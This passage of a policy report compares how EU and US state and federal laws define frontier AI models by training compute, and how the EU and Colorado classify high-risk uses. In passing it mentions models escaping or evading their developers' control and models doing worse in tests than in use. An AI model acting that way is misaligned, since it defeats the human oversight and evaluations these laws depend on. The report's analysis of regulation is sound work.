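| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus yearly outside audits | From January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

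The state laws define a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The EU's term "general-purpose AI model" means much the same thing.

### A stopgap number

The figure of 10^26 entered American policy as a temporary measure. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by its ability to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

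A developer could not apply that definition before training a model, and in 2023 there were few agreed tests for a finished one. So until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. The department never finished its rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

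The compute threshold remained in use after the executive order was revoked. California legislators had already put it in a 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and they used it again in the law he signed in September 2025. A 2025 bill in Congress that would require developers to submit models for federal evaluation used the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

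### The European presumption

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, when few people had used a general-purpose model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU had to rework the law in a hurry in 2023 to deal with generative AI. The reworked law sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

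The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model can meet both conditions and still not qualify, as with a large model that can only transcribe speech.

A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. With the notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic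 risks, which the Commission then accepts or rejects.

This right to rebut should become more useful over time, because the test compares a model with the most advanced models currently available. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model in 2026 may be able to show that the model is well behind the best systems. But the provider has to prove this, and the Act describes such cases as exceptional.

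The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, test results and how many people use the model. It presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

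Many companies modify a model that somebody else trained. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that does this becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute:

modification compute > original training compute / 3

If the company can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For example, a company that uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model becomes a provider if it can't find out the original's training compute, but not if it knows the figure was 10^26.

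### Three states and one template

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The bill was originally broader. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, and removed foundation models below the compute threshold.

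New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, defined large developers by a $100 million threshold for spending on computing. She signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

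A young AI company that spends billions of dollars from investors on training before it sells anything would have been a large developer under New York's original spending test, but it is not one under the current revenue test. The revenue test also counts income from any source, so a car maker that trained a very large model would be a large frontier developer even if it earned nothing from AI.

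Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law on July 6, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the law keeps the $500 million test. The law also adds an annual audit by an independent firm, which neither of the other states requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

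The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets different duties for the two levels of developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must report serious incidents within 72 hours and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a detailed safety framework and follow it, file a disclosure statement every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

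The penalty clause, however, covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but the attorney general can't use that clause to fine them for violations.

New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. Otherwise the Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, which leaves out few important models.

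### Counting the operations

The state laws and the EU count training compute in slightly different ways. New York includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. Developers now use a good deal of their compute in these later stages, so counting only the original run would leave much of it out.

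The EU total also includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model. The New York definition does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the EU rules than under New York's if its developer generated a lot of synthetic data.

The laws also differ on models that a company never releases. The American definitions apply once training begins, and New York requires large developers to assess the risks of using a model internally. The EU's duties mostly depend on placing the model on the market, and a company can fall outside them if it uses a model only for internal work that its products don't rely on.

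### "Catastrophic risk"

The compute line decides which models the state laws cover. What their developers must then look for depends on a second definition, "catastrophic risk", which borrows from the law on weapons. In New York it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

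- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's definition is nearly identical, and the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same figures.

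For weapons, this is close to the mass-casualty CBRN definitions in Carus's collection of WMD definitions. The AI laws also give a specific number where the 1996 Act has only "a significant number of people". This helps developers, who have to write their safety tests before any court has ruled on an incident.

The scale requirement also excludes minor cases like *Bond*. None of New York's definitions covers the term "chemical weapon", but if a chatbot had advised Carol Anne Bond, the harm would have been far below the threshold however the term is read.

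The phrase "a single incident" raises a different problem, which also came up with fentanyl. If a model helped 100 people each poison one victim, it would have contributed to 100 deaths but to no incident large enough to count. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the first draft of a federal bill left out the single-incident requirement. Its successor restored it.

New York's definition also leaves a gap for hacking. A model's help to a person counts only if it concerns a CBRN weapon, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped control. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital network and directed it at every step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however many patients died. Biden's order had treated powerful cyber capabilities as dangerous regardless of who was directing them.

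The term also excludes risks from information already available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Losses in share value don't count as property damage.

The EU defines systemic risk much more loosely, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in euros. Its definition covers risks from the most capable models that significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's introductory text mentions CBRN weapons, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks that developers should always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

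Biden's order used weapons capabilities to define which models it covered, whereas the state laws use them only after a model has passed the compute threshold. The developer of a model below the threshold therefore has no duties under these laws, even if it knows the model could give expert advice on biological weapons.

### A classified benchmark

The Trump administration chose a capability test to decide which models its own policy covers. In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. Companies may test their models this way, and the results identify "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then voluntarily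 give the government early access, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defenses.

Such a test could identify a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a compute threshold would miss, and leave out a very large one that isn't. But it would also leave out a model that was weak at hacking and strong at biology. A public benchmark would tell attackers which skills matter, so secrecy has the same advantage here as it had when Western governments kept Novichok agents out of the chemical weapons talks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cutoff is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

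A mistake about which models are covered should have little consequence for a company, because the order expressly rules out any mandatory license or pre-clearance. In practice, the arrangement may have become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said in December that a Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. It also reported that a White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. That deadline comes from voluntary commitments, so its scope is set by the list of companies that made them, which Reuters named as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

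### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills that would define a frontier model has passed either chamber. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It uses the 10^26 threshold. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the lighter duties. The draft would also block state laws on AI development for three years.

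*The FRONTIER Act.* Obernolte and Trahan introduced this bill on July 23, and Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of their draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees, where it remained. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 line but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, measured over the previous three years:

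| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, and the higher tiers carry all the duties of the lower ones. The spending test would catch a well-funded laboratory with modest sales, which the state laws treat as small, but not one with no sales. The bill also extends the weapons part of "catastrophic risk" to include help with a "cyber weapon", which would also cover hackers who direct a model themselves.

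The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of a clause that would stop states from adding their own safety rules. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

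Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) uses only the term "frontier labs" for the companies the act would regulate. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before release, which would widen the act's reach. It is the only one of the current bills with sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

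Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A definition has more serious consequences under a licensing system, because a model that meets it can't be released until the government approves.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote on X in October that a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25, the same as the EU's. He argued that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks opposes the draft, so his account should be read with some caution.

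### Three developers

Three invented companies show how the definitions work. All of them offer their models to customers in Europe and in the three states.

- *Alder* sells a chatbot that it trained from scratch. The original run took 3 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 10^25. Its revenue last year was $2 billion.
- *Birch* is a startup that spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a model. It earned $30 million last year and $45 million over three years, but spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money on AI development in that time.
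- *Cedar* is an insurance group with $20 billion in revenue. It downloaded a model that another company had trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and used 5 × 10^25 more to adapt it to insurance work. It now sells the result to other insurers.

| Law | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk presumed | Systemic risk presumed | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| California | Not covered | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Probably not covered |
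| New York, from 2027 | Not covered | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Probably not covered |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Not covered | Frontier developer, no audit | Probably not covered |

Alder's total of 4 × 10^25 operations is four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. In Europe, Alder could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its chatbot trails the leading models. Its $2 billion in revenue doesn't matter under the state laws, because their revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. Alder could become a frontier developer in the United States without starting a new model, because a little more than 6 × 10^25 operations of further reinforcement learning would bring its total past 10^26.

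Birch's model has the most compute of its own, but Birch has the least revenue. It has all the systemic-risk duties in Europe because the EU has no revenue test. Under the state laws, it must publish a short report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The Great American AI Act would not have covered it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Birch easily meets the $1 billion spending condition for the large tier but falls $5 million short on revenue.

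Cedar is the hardest case, though the European test is simple to apply. The threshold is a third of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 4 × 10^25. Cedar used 5 × 10^25, so it becomes a provider. If it had used 10^24, which is still a lot for adapting a model, it would have been far below the threshold.

In the states, whether Cedar is covered depends on how a court reads two sentences together. Cedar's model is a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Cedar used only half that amount. Cedar is therefore probably not covered, because otherwise the quoted words would have no effect. A regulator could answer that the law requires it to count the original run, whoever paid for it. Cedar's insurance revenue would then make it a large frontier developer, subject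 to every duty in the Act.

The June order could change the result for all three. If Alder's chatbot scored well on the classified hacking benchmark, it would be a covered frontier model even with the lowest total of the three, and Birch's might not be.

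## Which uses of AI does the law call high-risk?

The frontier laws cover a model because of the computing power used to build it, while other AI laws cover a system because of the job it does, such as ranking job applicants, regardless of the model's size. The most detailed example is the EU AI Act's category of high-risk AI systems, which is separate from its rules for general-purpose models. A high-risk system's "provider", the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must reduce its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Organizations that use the system have lighter duties. Classifying a system as high-risk doesn't ban it, although other parts of the Act ban some uses of AI.

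Article 6 of the Act classifies a system as high-risk based on either its role in a regulated product or its use for a listed purpose.

### Products that already need a safety check

Annex I of the Act lists existing EU safety laws for products such as toys, medical devices and elevators. An AI system is high-risk under this route if it meets two conditions, which the European Commission explains on its help desk for the Act:

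1. It is one of these products, or a safety component of one.
2. The product-safety law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The AI Act uses the outside assessment as a proxy for danger, relying on lawmakers' earlier decisions about which products were risky enough to need an independent check. Congress similarly borrowed the definition of "destructive device" from gun law in 1994. The AI Act's borrowing fits better, because the Act and the earlier product rules are both concerned with products that could injure people.

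Suppose an elevator has one AI system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger and another that sends empty cars to the busiest floors. The door system is a safety component. The dispatch system only saves time, and amendments in 2026 made clear that software used solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as one. But under the amended text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. If a fault in the dispatch software could move a car while someone was stepping out, the software would be a safety component even if the manufacturer called it an efficiency tool.

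### The list of sensitive uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. The essential services entries, for example, include software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that rates only companies. The law-enforcement entries don't cover an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, because the firm is meeting its own legal obligations and not acting for the police.

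Almost every entry depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The chemical weapons treaty also has a purpose test, but it concerns whoever holds the chemical, while the AI Act's test mainly concerns the provider and applies before anyone has used the product. This makes the AI Act's test easier to apply, because a regulator can rely on the provider's documents and doesn't have to prove what someone was thinking.

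### The exemption

A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers don't have to estimate harm to claim this exemption. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system qualifies if it meets at least one of four conditions, even if some risk remains. A system that meets none of them stays high-risk, however harmless it seems. The table gives the Commission's examples.

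| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels papers in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags errors in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different decision |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgment | Finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Derives criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
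| Prepares for a later assessment | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide a particular claim |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it doesn't always involve judging them. But a tool that checks whether hiring decisions followed company policy loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. As a result, the exemption mostly covers software that handles documents or general information.

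Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt. Before selling it, they must write an assessment that explains its purpose, why it is on the list, which condition it meets and why it doesn't involve profiling. They must also register it in an EU database and give the assessment to regulators on request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept a simplified registration requirement after the EU's data protection authorities objected. Declaring a system exempt saves a provider a lot of work, and regulators can use the database to see which providers have done so. They can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

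### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and gives employers a ranked list of the best five applicants. The software isn't part of a regulated product, so only Annex III matters. The employment entry there covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, specifically including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the software is on the list. The exemption doesn't apply, because ranking candidates is itself an evaluation and almost certainly involves profiling. The software is therefore high-risk, even if recruiters are free to ignore its ranking.

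Now suppose the company removes the ranking, and the software copies each applicant's qualifications and past jobs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft treats this as exempt, but the reason is unclear because the draft describes the work as a narrow procedural task and cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either condition would be enough for an exemption, but the provider has to name the one it relies on in its written assessment.

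The draft classes a similar product as high-risk. A recruiter enters criteria such as years of experience, and the tool searches online profiles and the agency's own CVs to produce a shortlist. But a recruiter who types "five years' experience" into the exempt database also gets a shorter list of people. The difference is presumably how much the software decides who is a good match, and providers would have to argue this for each product. They can't avoid the question by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

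If the company instead sells its matching software to job seekers, to help them tailor a CV or find suitable vacancies, the software isn't on the list. The code might be nearly identical, but its purpose is to advise applicants rather than choose between them.

### A chatbot that a recruiter uses

A recruiter could get the same ranking by pasting 40 CVs into a general chatbot and asking for the best five. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on how its provider has presented it. In its general principles for classification, the European Commission distinguishes three situations:

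- The provider presents the chatbot as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The intended purpose then includes those uses, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable, and the chatbot is high-risk.
- The terms of service forbid hiring decisions, but the advertising shows a recruiter comparing candidates. The chatbot is still high-risk, because a bare exclusion doesn't outweigh the rest of the provider's materials.
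- The provider excludes hiring clearly and concretely in all its materials. Hiring is then outside the intended purpose, and the chatbot isn't high-risk on that ground.

An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties. Article 25 of the EU AI Act gives those duties to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm Paul Weiss thinks this could cover businesses that configure or fine-tune a general-purpose model for a listed use. An employer that gave the chatbot standing instructions to rank every applicant would probably be covered. It is much less clear whether a recruiter who once pasted in CVs to be ranked has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, although the applicants were ranked in the same way. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

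The draft gives chatbot companies a strong incentive to write careful exclusions, because doing so costs far less than meeting the high-risk requirements. The exclusions might discourage some employers from using chatbots to rank people, but they don't make the rankings fairer. The draft also isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How many systems are high-risk?

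In its 2021 impact assessment for the proposed Act, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. In a late 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, about a third expected their own systems to be high-risk.

In March 2023 the appliedAI Institute in Munich published a more careful test. It classified 106 AI systems that companies used for tasks such as hiring, customer service and accounting, and found that 18 percent were high-risk, 42 percent were not, and 40 percent were unclear. The true share in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, which is entirely above the Commission's range.

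The institute chose systems to cover the main departments of a large company, so the sample doesn't show what share of all AI systems is high-risk. The study also used a draft of the law that predated the four conditions for exemption, which would remove some document-handling systems from the high-risk category. The 40 percent figure is more informative, because specialists who read the text closely couldn't classify two systems in five. Much of the uncertainty concerned infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The Commission has since answered some of these questions in its draft examples, especially on employment.

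### Late guidance and the 2026 delay

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026, six months before the Annex III duties were due to begin. The Commission missed the deadline and published a draft on May 19, according to its web page for the guidelines. It took comments until June 23 (McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*), and the guidelines were still a draft in late July.

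The technical standards were even later. The Act presumes that a system meets its requirements if it follows official European standards, so companies were counting on them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) notes that some governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

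In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun (Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026)).

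| Route | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause and complained of unclear and overlapping rules. They argued that a company can't budget for compliance until it knows whether its product is high-risk, and may spend heavily on unnecessary documentation. The 2023 study supports them on borderline systems. But missing guidelines don't explain a delay for CV-ranking software, which has been on the list since the 2021 proposal. The missing standards are a better argument for delay because they affect every provider. Standards are optional under the Act, but without them each company must work out for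 itself what terms such as "appropriate" accuracy mean.

Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that BEUC, the European consumer organization, thought the agreement weakened key protections. More than 100 civil society groups had already condemned the wider package of digital amendments in November 2025. They argue that these systems already rank, score and refuse people, and that postponing the duties rewards companies that didn't prepare. Industry associations were also dissatisfied, because they had wanted the EU to simplify the Act further.

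The delay may also have a lasting effect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for listed uses will apply to a system on the market before December 2, 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. An employer could buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool ever having to meet the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Discrimination and data protection law apply throughout, but they don't require the same testing and documentation before a sale.

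### Colorado's "consequential decisions"

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024, the first broad AI law in an American state. It never took effect. Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, the AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

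The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the term "high-risk". It covers systems used to "materially influence" a "consequential decision" about a person. These decisions concern education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

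Unlike the EU's law, Colorado's classifies an AI system mainly by what its user does with it. The two laws classify several hiring tools differently.

| System | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks CVs for an employer | High-risk | Covered if the ranking affects the decision |
| Searchable database of CVs | Exempt | Not covered |
| Chatbot whose maker clearly excludes hiring, used to rank CVs | Not high-risk, though the employer may become a provider | Employer probably covered |
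| Targeted job advertising | Usually high-risk | Not covered, because advertising is excluded |
| Platform that ranks freelancers for customers | High-risk | Probably not covered, because the job must be as an employee |

Colorado's focus on actual use has an advantage when an employer ranks job applicants with a chatbot, because the employer has duties even if the chatbot's maker has none. The employer has to tell applicants about the system and, within 30 days of rejecting anyone, explain the system's role. Rejected applicants can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, if that is commercially reasonable. The maker has duties only if it marketed or configured the chatbot for consequential decisions. Colorado also excludes chatbots that give consumers information, if nobody intends them for such decisions and a usage policy forbids it. The employer would find it hard to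 claim that exclusion, since it plainly intends the use.

But a test based on use is harder to check in advance. A European regulator can read a product's documentation before anyone buys it, whereas Colorado's attorney general has to find out how much an employer relied on a score. Colorado's duties are also lighter than Europe's. The law that replaced its 2024 act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement.

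According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same day, and published an interim draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and the Chamber pointed out that this promise was not binding. The Chamber also wanted a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

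## What should the boundary around frontier AI measure?

The frontier laws set their boundary mainly by training compute, and the high-risk laws by use. Legislators could instead use a model's capabilities or its developer's size. Regulators learn each of these at a different time and from different people, so each measure misses different cases.

| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Who can check it | A dangerous case it misses |
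|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips | A smaller model trained with better methods |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | People with access to the model | A model that does worse in tests than in use |
| Company size | From the company's accounts | Auditors and tax authorities | A small firm, or someone who downloads a model |
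| Use | When somebody sells or uses a product | Regulators who read the product's documents | Theft or crime, which nobody declares |

### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for compute in detail. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the total compute before they start. A regulator can therefore require protection against theft during training, when nobody can yet test the finished model. A cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. A high threshold also spares start-ups and universities, because training costs rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the main training run costs about $70 million for a 10^26 model and about $7 million for a 10^25 model.

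The claim that compute tracks risk has three links. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model is more useful to criminals and does more damage when it fails. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is perfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

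They also argued that compute is a hard measure to game. Nvidia could slow the links on a chip and keep most of the chip's value, but a developer that cuts its training compute gets a worse model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that measuring compute suited regulators while developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage of training, because officials could follow the race by tracking chips and electricity.

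In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published the best-known objections to compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to write into law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had neglected the purpose of the thresholds, which is to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is imprecise, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody takes a closer look at it.

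Developers can make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute:

- *Computation at the time of use.* The model works through a problem at length, or answers 100 times and software keeps the best answer.
- *Distillation.* A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which takes far less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch.
- *Fine-tuning.* A developer adapts an existing model, typically with less than 1 percent of the compute of the original run.

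In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord thought that heavy computation at the time of use could make training-compute thresholds unworkable, because it could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it. Adding that computation to the legal total would not work well, since the total would then depend on how each customer ran the model. But the gains from extra computation diminish, and Ord doubted that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase.

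### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the required compute falls. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it fell about fourfold a year. A third estimate, based on falling prices and adjusted for cheaper hardware, was about threefold a year.

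If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that first took C operations needs, t years later,

C / g^t.

At threefold a year, what took 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 / 27 after three years, or about 4 × 10^24.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
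| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Suppose a developer is the first to achieve some ability, and uses just enough compute to fall under the American laws. Within a year, anyone who reproduced that ability with the latest methods would therefore fall outside those laws. After three years, they would be below the European threshold too. The estimates are rough, since Amodei's is a guess and Epoch's rests on models from 2012 to 2023. But they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because even a twofold yearly gain would reduce the compute needed to 1.25 × 10^25 in three years.

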